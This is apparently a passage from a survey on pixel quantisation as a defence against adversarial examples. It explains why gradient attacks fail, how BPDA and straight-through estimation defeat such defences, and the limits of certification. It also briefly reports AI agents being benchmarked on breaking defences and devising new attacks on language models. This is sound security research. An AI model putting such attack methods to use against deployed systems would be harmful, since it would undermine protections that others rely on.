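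The result of He and colleagues stands for colour pictures, because Xu and colleagues ran their adaptive test only on MNIST. They lacked a suitable implementation of one of their smoothing filters. The strict alarm level would not have been usable on CIFAR-10 anyway, because squeezing changes the classifier's answers on clean pictures so much that the alarm level has to be 1.14 to keep false alarms near 5%. At that level, 57% of the probability can move from one label to others without triggering the detector. The attacked CIFAR-10 pictures had a mean score of 0.168, far below that level, though they were made for a somewhat different set of squeezers.

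Xu and colleagues also tried moving the one-bit threshold at random, which amounts to adding noise before rounding.

### Why the gradient disappears

The attack on feature squeezing worked around the quantiser by luck and repetition. To see why an ordinary gradient attack fails, write qᵢ = Q(xᵢ) for the rounded value of pixel i. The chain rule splits the effect of the pixel on the loss into two factors:

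∂L/∂xᵢ = (∂L/∂qᵢ) × Q′(xᵢ)

The first factor is how much the classifier's output changes when the rounded pixel changes. The second is how much the rounded pixel changes when the original pixel changes slightly.

An eight-level quantiser rounds every value between about 0.214 and 0.357 to 2/7. Moving the earlier pixel from 0.34 to 0.339 or 0.341 therefore does not change the output, and Q′ is zero. The same is true of any pixel that is not on a threshold. At a threshold, the output jumps and Q′ does not exist. The product is therefore zero for practically every pixel, however sensitive the classifier is to it.

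Because every gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image, and PGD never leaves its random starting point, so it only adds random noise. A researcher who runs PGD through the quantiser in this way will measure high robust accuracy for almost any classifier, robust or not.

The weakness is still there, though. Raising the pixel to 0.37 moves it up a whole level, which may change the answer if the classifier is sensitive to that pixel. The gradient doesn't show this because it describes the effect of an infinitely small change, while the attacker can make one large enough to cross a threshold. The quantiser also doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier is as sensitive as before to the picture it receives, and an attacker only needs another way to find out what it is sensitive to.

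Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem shattered gradients. They use "obfuscated gradients" as the general term for defences that deprive an attacker of a useful gradient, whether through a step like rounding, randomness, or computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same classification.

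They also list symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious. PGD can do everything FGSM can and more, so if FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has probably got stuck at a local optimum. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger perturbations should increase the success rate. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture, so any failure there is due to a flaw in the attack.

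### Attacking through the quantiser

The remedy is to lie to the attack about Q′. A quantiser's output is always close to its input, so over distances longer than a step it behaves roughly like the function that returns its input unchanged. That function has a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues run the real quantiser forwards and put 1 in place of Q′ when computing the gradient:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ∂L/∂qᵢ

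This substitution is the straight-through estimator, which comes from earlier work on neural networks by Bengio and colleagues.

1. Round the current picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded picture, as if the quantiser were not there.
3. Use that gradient to take a small step from the *unrounded* picture.
4. Bring any pixel that has left the budget back to its limit, and repeat.

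Because the attack keeps the unrounded picture, small steps add up even while the rounded picture stays the same. Suppose the attack follows the gradient and raises the pixel at 0.34 in steps of 0.005. The pixel goes to 0.345, 0.350 and 0.355, and its rounded value remains 2/7. At 0.360 it has passed the threshold at 0.357, and its rounded value becomes 3/7. The whole move is 0.02, well within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of about 0.03. A pixel that starts too far from a threshold never crosses it, but moving that pixel doesn't weaken the attack.

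BPDA, the general form, replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass, when computing gradients. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out.

An attack should keep the real quantiser on the forward pass, so that it measures how the classifier responds to the picture it will actually receive. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. The earlier attack by He and colleagues in effect did the same, because it ran the search without the quantiser and rounded only to check the result. This may be why it needed restarts and why its distortions were larger than necessary.

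### Thermometer encoding

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded defences with mathematical proofs and examined nine that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

One of the seven was thermometer encoding (Buckman et al., 2018), which quantises each pixel but passes the result to the network as a string of bits instead of one rounded number. With ten levels, each pixel becomes ten bits, and the k-th bit is 1 if the pixel is greater than k/10. A pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like a thermometer filled to the sixth mark.

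The ten-bit encoding was meant to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. When each pixel is a single number, a network's first layer can only multiply it by a weight. Ten bits give the layer ten weights per pixel, so it can respond strongly at one threshold and weakly at the next.

Ordinary gradient attacks fail on bits, so the designers built an attack for the encoded inputs. Under that attack, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Adding adversarial training raised this to 80%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone.

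Their results already contained one of the warning signs. Perturbations computed on a different model and then transferred reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the attack with full access achieved. Full access should never make an attacker less effective, so the full-access attack must have been a poor one.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit on the backward pass with a ramp that stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises steadily:

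min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

where l is the number of levels. Accuracy without adversarial training fell to 1% at half the original budget and to 0% at the full one, no better than an ordinary network. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%.

That 30% is also below what adversarial training achieves alone, so adding the quantiser made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network trained on perturbations from the designers' weaker attack and did not learn to resist stronger ones. A defender needs gradients to generate strong attacks for training, and a quantiser that hides them from an attacker hides them from the defender too.

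### Image transformations

Guo and colleagues (2017) proposed cleaning up pictures before classification and tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two new ones. The first new one drops pixels at random and then rebuilds the picture, and the second rebuilds it from patches of clean pictures. The best transformation kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried. Their own attacks with full access to the model failed, and they attributed much of this to the randomness in the new transformations.

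Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five defences. The straight-through estimator was enough to defeat bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues had included only as baselines. For random transformations, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random draws. Against the strongest of the five defences, their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. It used the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues had considered, about a hundredth of the image's ℓ2 norm.

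Later researchers treat this question as largely settled for simple filters. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) says that JPEG compression, colour-bit reduction and blurring are largely ineffective against adaptive attacks, and that BPDA with the straight-through substitution is often enough to defeat them. It leaves open how to evaluate more complicated preprocessing. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* likewise tests quantisers, including ones with levels chosen from the data, against attacks with full access to the model.

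The same filters still do well against attacks that don't account for them. *MissClick* (2026) describes an attack on models that look at a screenshot and return the coordinates of the place to click. The attack made one such model, OS-Atlas, click in the wrong place on 75% of the screens it had got right. JPEG compression or a slight blur brought this below 21%, though JPEG also cut the model's clean accuracy from 84% to 79%. *MissClick* states that the attack took no account of either filter, so this result, like the table for feature squeezing, is a poor guide to how the filters would perform against an attack designed with them in mind.

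### Attackers who see only the answers

All these adaptive attacks assume that the attacker can inspect the model and its preprocessing. Someone attacking an online service usually can't, and gets back only a label. Secrecy might then protect a quantiser that would otherwise be easy to defeat.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested this on an ImageNet classifier in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Attacks that use only labels typically start with a picture that the classifier gets wrong and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. To choose a direction, the attacker submits many copies with small random changes and notes which of them change the label. A quantiser rounds away many of these small changes, so the classifier receives the same picture repeatedly and the attacker wastes queries.

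A four-bit quantiser interfered substantially with the attack when the attacker did not know about it. It raised the mean ℓ2 distance between the adversarial pictures and the originals from 3.6, with no preprocessing, to 9.7.

An attacker who knows about the quantiser can avoid most of the waste. The improved attack rounds each trial picture before submitting it and records the direction in which the rounded picture moved, so its estimate uses only changes that survive rounding. It then passes that estimate back through a smooth version of the quantiser, much as BPDA does. Finally, it looks for the picture closest to the original that still rounds to the same adversarial picture. This makes the perturbation smaller because a pixel only has to cross a threshold, and the quantiser moves it the rest of the way to the next level.

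With these changes the mean distance fell to 3.1, slightly less than with no quantiser. Rounding remained partly effective when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. For the best attack of that kind, the distance was 19.1 with no quantiser, 56.4 with an unknown one and 28.8 with a known one, so even an informed attacker had to make changes about 50% larger than with no quantiser. More queries did not make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In tests with resizing and JPEG compression, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attack still needed larger changes than the informed one.

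The attacker can also find out what the preprocessing is. In the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, the attacker first finds two pictures that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. These pictures are so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any further change will push both to the same side. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and alters both pictures in a way that preprocessor would erase. For a quantiser, that means changing pixel values without taking any across a threshold. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two pictures as before, so neither label changes. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change.

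On public models hosted by Hugging Face, identifying the preprocessing took about 50 queries for common resizing settings, 52 for cropping, 70 for JPEG compression and 632 for resizing to an arbitrary size. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try to identify a quantiser, but bit-depth reduction has only seven settings below eight bits, so an attacker would have few to test. Levels chosen from a private dataset would take longer to work out. In either case the attacker has to identify the thresholds only once and can then attack any number of pictures, so keeping them secret only delays the attack.

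### Automated attacks

Until recently, an adaptive attack needed an expert to read the defence's code and work out what to approximate. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can do this. It gives an AI agent a defence's code and 1,000 images, which the agent must perturb within the standard ℓ∞ budget. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from published research, including feature squeezing and thermometer encoding, and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to below half the accuracy on clean images.

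In March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% and 21% respectively. Working in stages on the 51 research defences, the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. When it could run a defence but not obtain gradients, the cause was almost always a step with no derivative, which is the problem BPDA addresses.

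No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. These failures had nothing to do with the strength of the defences. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

Those scores are from early-2025 models. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents built on Claude had devised new attacks that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. The attacks were on language models and assumed full access to them, so they do not test image quantisers directly. According to *Claudini*, the agents mainly recombined ideas from earlier attacks, and the same approach could be used to test any newly proposed defence. A plain quantiser would be one of the easier targets, since the straight-through attack that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018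 takes only a few lines of code.

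## When does quantisation provably remove a perturbation?

An attack on a classifier behind a quantiser has to push at least one pixel value across a threshold. If every value in an image is farther from the nearest threshold than the attack can move it, the attack fails, however much the attacker knows about the defence.

### The distance to the nearest threshold

Let m be the distance from a pixel value x to the nearest threshold. An attacker with budget ε can move the value anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. If m is larger than ε, there is no threshold in that range, so the quantiser outputs the same level as before:

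Q(x + δ) = Q(x) for every change δ of size at most ε, provided that ε < m

When this holds for every pixel, the classifier receives the same rounded picture with and without the attack, so it returns the same label. The proof applies to any classifier and any method of choosing the changes, so BPDA does no better here than random noise. The label may still be wrong, because the classifier can misclassify the rounded picture even without an attack.

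With evenly spaced levels, a value exactly on a level is half a step from the nearest threshold, so the quantiser erases any perturbation smaller than Δ/2. If the clean value is already a distance η from its level, it has used up part of that margin, and the condition becomes

η + ε < Δ/2

Here η corresponds to the sender's own error in a digital circuit. Voltage standards limit that error, but nothing comparable limits η in a picture.

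### Inputs that are already binary

Binary inputs meet the condition exactly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs whose values are all −1 or +1. A threshold at 0 is one unit away from both, so thresholding undoes any attack with ε below 1.

Schmidt and colleagues use this to show how much a threshold can matter. In their model, each of two classes has its own fixed list of d values, and an example is a copy of its class's list with each value flipped with probability ½ − τ, where τ is small. Any single value is a poor clue to the class, but a linear classifier that combines all d of them can achieve an error rate of at most 1% after training on just one example. Without a threshold, no linear classifier withstands an attacker who may change each value by more than 3τ, because the small changes add up. Putting a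 threshold in front of the same classifier keeps its error rate at or below 1% for any ε below 1. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse a similar model with normally distributed values, and prove that no method can learn a robust classifier from so few examples in that model, so a threshold cannot help.

*Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarantee to a classifier that would otherwise be fragile. Each of its features is a parity, which is +1 if an even number of certain input bits are 1 and −1 if an odd number are, so flipping any one of those bits reverses the feature. A quantum circuit helps to choose the bits during training, but the finished classifier can run on an ordinary computer. Without rounding, FGSM could reduce its accuracy sharply. With rounding, accuracy on binary inputs stayed exactly at its clean value up to ε = 0.3 and dropped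 sharply at 0.5, where a changed value can reach the threshold. Although FGSM is a weak attack, a stronger one would have done no better below 0.5, because rounding restores the original input. Kim and colleagues attribute the protection to the "inference interface" and do not claim that the model itself is robust. Rounding would protect any classifier of binary inputs just as well.

### Handwritten digits

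MNIST digits are nearly binary. If pixels are rounded to one bit, an attacker with the standard perturbation budget of 0.3 can flip only the grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8.

Chen, Wu and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can push about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median digit image across the rounding threshold. The guarantee therefore covers 94% of the pixels in a typical image but not the image as a whole. The attacker can make the other 47 pixels black or white in any combination, which gives 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion, possible rounded images.

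Chen and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker can do with those pixels by running 100 steps of BPDA at a budget of 0.3. For the backward pass, they replaced the quantiser with a smooth weighted average of the levels, in which nearer levels count for more. Rounding to two levels raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 75.39%, and clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.76%. In an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy rose from 92.72% to 97.32%. These are large gains against an attacker who knows the threshold, though a better attack might find more errors.

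### A model of pictures built from codewords

Chen and colleagues explain the success on MNIST with an idealised model of a picture. Each pixel first takes one of k codewords, any two of which are at least a distance Γ apart, and noise then shifts the pixel by at most Γ/8. For a black-and-white picture, the codewords are 0 and 1, and Γ is 1.

The defender does not know the codewords and has to estimate them from the training images. The method takes the most common pixel value as the first level, deletes all pixels close to it, and repeats these steps on the remaining pixels to find the other levels. Given enough training data, each level is very likely to lie within a small distance ν of a true codeword. The value of ν depends mainly on how widely the noise spreads, and the proof requires Γ to be more than 16ν.

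If the attacker changes each pixel by up to 5ν, a pixel can be Γ/8 + 5ν from its true codeword, and so at most Γ/8 + 6ν from the defender's version of it. By the same reasoning, it is at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from every other level. The first distance is smaller when Γ > 16ν, so the quantiser still maps the pixel to the right level. In the black-and-white case, ν can be almost 1/16, so the defence withstands changes of up to about 0.31, just above the standard MNIST budget.

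The only error left is the defender's own, because every pixel that should be white becomes the defender's slightly different white, which is off by at most ν. Chen and colleagues thus reduce an attack of size 5ν to an error of size ν, which is all the classifier has to handle. This error is also much easier to handle because it is the same for every pixel of a given level and the attacker cannot choose it. The factor of five is not special, as the argument works for any ε below 3Γ/8 − ν. A defender who knew the codewords exactly could therefore withstand changes of almost 0.375 in a black-and-white picture.

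The proof depends mostly on the model's first step, which assumes that something equivalent to a digital sender puts every pixel close to an agreed level before the attacker changes it. Dark ink on white paper roughly meets this condition. But a grey pixel at the edge of a pen stroke might have a value of 0.3, which is more than 1/8 from both black and white, and the proof does not cover a picture that contains such a pixel.

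### Checking every combination

For real pictures, Chen and colleagues compute a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer on a given picture. They first list the levels that an attacker could move each pixel to. Suppose a pixel is at distance a from its nearest level and at distance b from another. An attack can increase a by at most ε and reduce b by at most ε, so it cannot move the pixel to the other level if b is at least a + 2ε.

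At a budget of 0.1, a pixel of 0.3 is 0.3 from black and 0.7 from white. These distances differ by more than 0.2, twice the budget, so the pixel always becomes black. A pixel of 0.45 is 0.45 from black and 0.55 from white. These distances differ by only 0.1, so the attacker can make the pixel either black or white.

The next step is to run the classifier on every combination of reachable levels. If every combination gets the correct label, no attack within the budget can succeed. Ten undecided pixels give 1,024 combinations, but thirty give over a billion. Chen and colleagues therefore set a limit of 2²⁵ to 2³⁰ combinations, depending on the budget, and counted any picture above it as uncertified. The table gives their results for 10,000 MNIST test pictures.

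| Budget ε | Certified | Wrong label found | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The result at 0.1 was higher than 94.18%, the best earlier figure that Chen and colleagues cite, which came from a much more complicated method. The fall above 0.1 is almost entirely due to pictures with too many combinations to check. At 0.3, the search found a wrong label for only two of 10,000 pictures, but it could not be completed for 9,567.

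The unchecked pictures may still be vulnerable, because they have the most grey pixels and so give an attacker the most freedom. The true robust accuracy at 0.3 lies between the 4.31% with a proof and the roughly 97% that survived BPDA. More computing power would narrow this gap only slowly. For a picture with 47 undecided pixels, a computer testing a million combinations per second would need about four and a half years.

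### Thresholds that a network learns by itself

Adversarial training on MNIST can produce thresholds without anyone designing them. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust network, which has 32 filters. A filter normally computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the picture. The robust network used only three of its filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so its output depended on one pixel x:

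max(0, αx − β)

If α is positive, the output is zero for every value below β/α, so slightly brightening a black pixel has no effect on the rest of the network. Above β/α the output rises steadily, so the filter, unlike a quantiser, passes on changes to bright pixels.

Mądry and colleagues then built these features into networks by hand, hoping to avoid adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Schmidt and colleagues had more success replacing the first layer with two fixed filters of this kind, with thresholds at ε and 1 − ε. This change alone made the network nearly as robust as the best published models at a budget of 0.1. Their version may have worked because the budget was smaller. Combined with adversarial training, the fixed filters also reduced the number of training images needed for a robust network. They made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

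Thresholds inside a network can also mislead an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same sparse filters in another robust MNIST network and repeats a suggestion by Mądry and colleagues that these filters hide the gradient. But it found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and how much the gradient was hidden.

Hidden gradients might explain an odd result in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. They put a two-level quantiser in front of a network from Mądry and colleagues and reached 97.32% robust accuracy. Training the network adversarially on rounded pictures should have helped, but its robust accuracy was then only 92.89%. BPDA computes gradients at the rounded picture, where dark pixels are exactly 0. If the first layer outputs nothing there, the gradient doesn't indicate that turning a pixel white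 would change the answer. The attack may therefore have missed successful perturbations, in which case 97.32% is too high.

### Proofs without a full list

A program called a SAT solver can often prove that a picture is safe without testing every combination. It searches for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Whenever the values set so far lead to a contradiction, the solver works out which of them caused it and never tries those together again. This can rule out millions of combinations at once.

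Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, use a solver to check networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1 and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They translate the network into a logical formula and add the condition that some picture within the budget gets a wrong label. The solver either finds such a picture, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists, and that proof is a certificate.

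They also quantise the input, using a step slightly larger than 2ε. For MNIST they chose 0.61, since their largest ε was 0.3. At that ε, an attacker can move a pixel within a range 0.6 wide, which contains at most one threshold, so each pixel can reach at most two levels. One true-or-false variable per pixel can therefore describe every quantised input the attacker can produce.

This makes the search smaller, but the attacker can still change the quantised values of many pixels. The thresholds are at 0.305 and 0.915, so a budget of 0.3 can't change a black pixel's level, but a white pixel is only 0.085 from a threshold. The network has to give the right answer even when white pixels drop a level, and Jia and Rinard trained it adversarially to do this.

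Jia and Rinard's larger network had 96.36% clean accuracy on MNIST, and at a budget of 0.3 the solver certified 77.59% of the test pictures, taking about 0.12 seconds for each. At 0.1, a network trained for that budget reached 91.68% certified accuracy. Binarising did not make the networks more robust than ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard cite an ordinary network with 80.68% certified accuracy at 0.3, but checking each picture took about seven seconds. Certificates for ordinary networks are also less reliable, because computers round decimal numbers and few verifiers account for the resulting errors. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) also lists freedom from these errors as an advantage of binarised networks.

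The solver reached a definite answer for nearly every image, so its results can be used to check how well gradient attacks measure robustness. For the network trained at 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 87.90%, but the true robust accuracy was 77.59%. For the network trained at 0.1 and tested at 0.3, the figures were 86.98% and 40.14%. Binarised networks have steps in every layer, so they obscure gradients more than an ordinary network behind a quantiser does, but an error of 47 points is still a good reason to distrust any robust accuracy measured with only one gradient attack.

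A solver is not always fast. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a binarised network ever gives a particular answer is NP-complete, even when its inputs are binary, so no known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly. In one of Jia and Rinard's tests, the solver averaged about 40 minutes per picture, even with a one-hour limit. When they trained the network to use neurons that switch after only a few of their inputs are on, the average fell to 0.005 seconds, but clean accuracy also fell, from 98.88% to 96.26%.

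When a model has only a few inputs, one can check every combination of their quantised values. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. Rounding these to 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 levels leaves only 860,672 different inputs, and one processor core ran the network on all of them in under a second. Every sensor reading rounds to one of these inputs, so the check covers every reading. Earlier simulations had found that advice based on the nearest table entry was effective, which supports rounding this coarsely. The same check is infeasible for one-bit images of MNIST size, because there are about 10²³⁶ of them.

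Each certificate for MNIST covers only the inputs near one test image. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stronger requirement. For every possible pair of inputs that differ by at most a few levels in each numerical feature, the network must give both the same label if it is confident enough about one of them. The confidence condition is needed because two neighbouring inputs on either side of a boundary between labels would otherwise always break the rule.

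Kresse and colleagues used the same method to check whether changing only a person's ethnicity or gender could change a network's confident answer. Their networks are made of logic gates, take thermometer-encoded inputs with at most 20 levels, and classify records about people with 7 to 16 features each. The solver finished within eight hours for all the networks except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the dataset with 16 features. A proof about all inputs is therefore possible for records this small, but an MNIST image has almost fifty times as many values as a record with 16 features.

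### Fewer but larger changes

The distance condition protects an image only when the attacker must keep the change to every pixel small. ℓ0 attacks can change a few pixels by a large amount, which is why rounding did badly against them in the feature-squeezing tests.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, compared several classifiers under all three measures of perturbation size. One was an ordinary network trained and tested on one-bit pictures. Another was their own ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which learns to generate digits of each class and chooses the class that can best reproduce the picture. They ran many attacks on each classifier, including some that need no gradient, and counted a picture as correct only if every attack on it failed.

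| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with one-bit input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with one-bit input | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, rounding to one bit gave the ordinary network much of the protection of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network, but this gap depends partly on the chosen limit on perturbation size, because the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation had a median size of 0.34 for both networks. Chen and colleagues measured a higher accuracy, 80.91%, for an ordinary network retrained on rounded pictures, but the two studies used different networks and attacks. The 64% from Schott and colleagues combines several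 ℓ∞ attacks that succeeded on different pictures, and no single one reduced accuracy below 67%.

Against ℓ2 attacks, rounding lowered the accuracy of ABS from 80% to 39% and that of the ordinary network from 8% to 3%. An attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for the quantiser to turn it white. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the attacker can do this to nine pixels, because 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². The quantiser then raises each of them from 0.5 to 1, so the classifier receives a perturbation of size 3, twice the attacker's limit. Pixels that were already grey need even smaller changes.

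## Why does quantisation fail on photographs?

Photographs have no natural set of brightness levels to round to. Brightness changes gradually across a face or a wall, so pixels take nearly every value between black and white, and some lie close to a threshold wherever the defender puts it. A small perturbation that moves such a pixel across the threshold changes its rounded value by a full step. Rounding therefore erases many of the attacker's changes but enlarges a few, and in a linear score the two effects cancel on average.

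### Pixels between the levels

MNIST pixels are nearly binary, but CIFAR-10 pixels vary far more. Chen and colleagues counted about 4 million different colours in CIFAR-10's training pictures, roughly a quarter of all the colours an 8-bit image can record. They plotted samples of these colours in three dimensions, by red, green and blue value, and found no clear clusters. The colours were densest near grey, but the density fell gradually, leaving no natural gap for a threshold.

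The earlier arithmetic that made four-bit rounding look promising applies only to pixels exactly on a level, which can change by 8/255 without reaching a threshold. Only 16 of the 256 possible pixel values are levels. Any other value is at least 1/255 closer to a threshold, so a change of 8/255 can carry it across. If all 256 values were equally common, about 192 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture would be safe from an attacker with the standard budget, but the guarantee requires all 3,072 to be safe.

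Coarser rounding protects more values. With two levels, the single threshold is 0.5, and only about 6% of evenly spread values lie within 8/255 of it. But each value that crosses the threshold changes completely between black and white.

### The effect on a linear score

An idealised calculation shows how these two effects balance. Suppose that the score is linear, that all its weights have the same size, and that the pixel values spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that hurts the score. With the weights set to +1 or −1, the score of an unrounded picture shifts by nε, which for a CIFAR-10 picture and the standard budget is

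3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4

Now put a quantiser in front. A value that the attacker raises will reach the next level only if it started less than ε below a threshold. Thresholds are Δ apart, so for any ε up to Δ this is true of a share ε/Δ of the values. Each of them moves by Δ, and the rest do not move at all. The average shift per value is

(ε/Δ) × Δ = ε

which is the same as without the quantiser. The step cancels out, so the number of levels makes no difference to the average.

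With eight levels, Δ is 1/7 and about 22% of the 3,072 values, or 675, cross a threshold. Each moves by 1/7, so the total shift is again about 96.4. The exact number of crossings depends on where a picture's values lie. If they lie independently of one another, the total shift has a standard deviation of about 3.3 across pictures. With two levels, only about 96 values cross, but each moves by 1, so the average total is still 96.4. The standard deviation rises to about 9.7 because the total depends on fewer, larger jumps.

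Rounding also disturbs the clean picture. At eight levels it changes each value by about 9/255 on average, slightly more than the attacker does. But whether a value goes up or down is unrelated to the weights, so the effects on the score mostly cancel, typically shifting it by only 2.3. A classifier can therefore tolerate the rounding and still be fooled by a smaller perturbation.

The calculation so far assumes an attacker who moves every value, although 78% of those changes disappear. An attacker who knows the thresholds can leave those values alone and move each of the others only just far enough to cross. The values that cross start at distances between 0 and ε from their thresholds, so they need to move by ε/2 on average. The total absolute change is then

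(ε/Δ) × (ε/2) × n

or about 11% of the original total, for the same effect on the score. The ℓ2 size of the perturbation falls to about 27% of what it was. By this measure, the quantiser helps an informed attacker by amplifying well-placed changes for free. Sitawarin and colleagues saw a mild form of this on ImageNet, where their informed attack ended slightly closer to the original pictures with a four-bit quantiser than without one.

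Pixel values in real photographs are correlated. In a clear sky, for example, neighbouring pixels have almost the same brightness, so they tend to cross a threshold together or not at all. This leaves the average shift unchanged but makes the total vary more between photographs than the figure of 3.3 implies, so some will be safer than average and others more exposed.

### Signals smaller than a step

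Audio engineers rely on the same effect to record sounds quieter than one quantisation step. Such sounds survive if the signal also contains noise about one step in size, which engineers call dither. Vanderkooy and Lipshitz (1984) wrote *Resolution Below the Least Significant Bit in Digital Systems with Dither* to correct the common belief that a quantiser loses any detail smaller than its step.

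Suppose a steady signal lies 0.3 of a step above a level. A plain quantiser rounds it down every time, and the 0.3 is lost. If random noise spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step is added first, the sum rounds up 30% of the time and down 70% of the time, so the output averages the true value, 0.3 of a step above the level. Over 1,000 readings, the average will typically be within about 0.015 of a step of that value.

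*Quantization and Dither* (Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, 1992) gives the general theory. Adding uniform noise exactly one step wide makes the average error zero for every input. A quantiser also preserves the average without added noise if the input itself varies in a suitable way, for example if it is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels.

The natural variation in a photograph's pixel values acts much like dither added before rounding. An adversarial perturbation is a weak signal spread over thousands of pixels, and its sign at each pixel matches the sign of the classifier's weight there. The classifier's weighted sum averages over the rounded values and so recovers the perturbation, much as an audio system recovers a faint tone.

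Averaging can recover much of the detail lost to rounding. Silicon Labs' *Improving ADC Resolution by Oversampling and Averaging* (2013), a guide for users of the company's analogue-to-digital converters, gives the rule that every fourfold increase in the number of readings adds one bit of resolution. With 256 readings, a 12-bit converter measures as finely as a 16-bit one, and the smallest temperature change it can detect falls from about 0.1 °C to less than 0.01 °C. The rule holds only if the noise is comparable to at least one step and the input is equally likely to lie anywhere between two neighbouring levels. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture met those conditions, averaging over them would add nearly six bits. The sum of values rounded to three bits would then be about as precise as if each had almost nine.

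The theory also explains why quantisation succeeds on handwritten digits. *Reducing the Error of an Averaged Quantiser*, by Eielsen, Leth and Fleming, shows that when the noise is much narrower than a step, the average output follows a softened staircase, nearly flat close to each level and steep close to each threshold. An audio engineer would hear this as distortion, but the defence relies on it. MNIST images have too little noise to act as dither, and their pixel values cluster at black and white, on the flat parts of the staircase, so a small perturbation has almost no effect even on the average output.

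### Networks are not linear

Against real networks, a perturbation computed for the original picture often works much worse on the rounded one, although the calculation predicts that it will work about as well. Belousov and colleagues attacked their DINOv2 classifier at a budget of 3/255 without taking the rounding into account. With plain two-level rounding, accuracy was 61.86% on clean pictures and 59.50% under PGD, so the attack lowered accuracy by only 2.36 percentage points beyond the loss from rounding.

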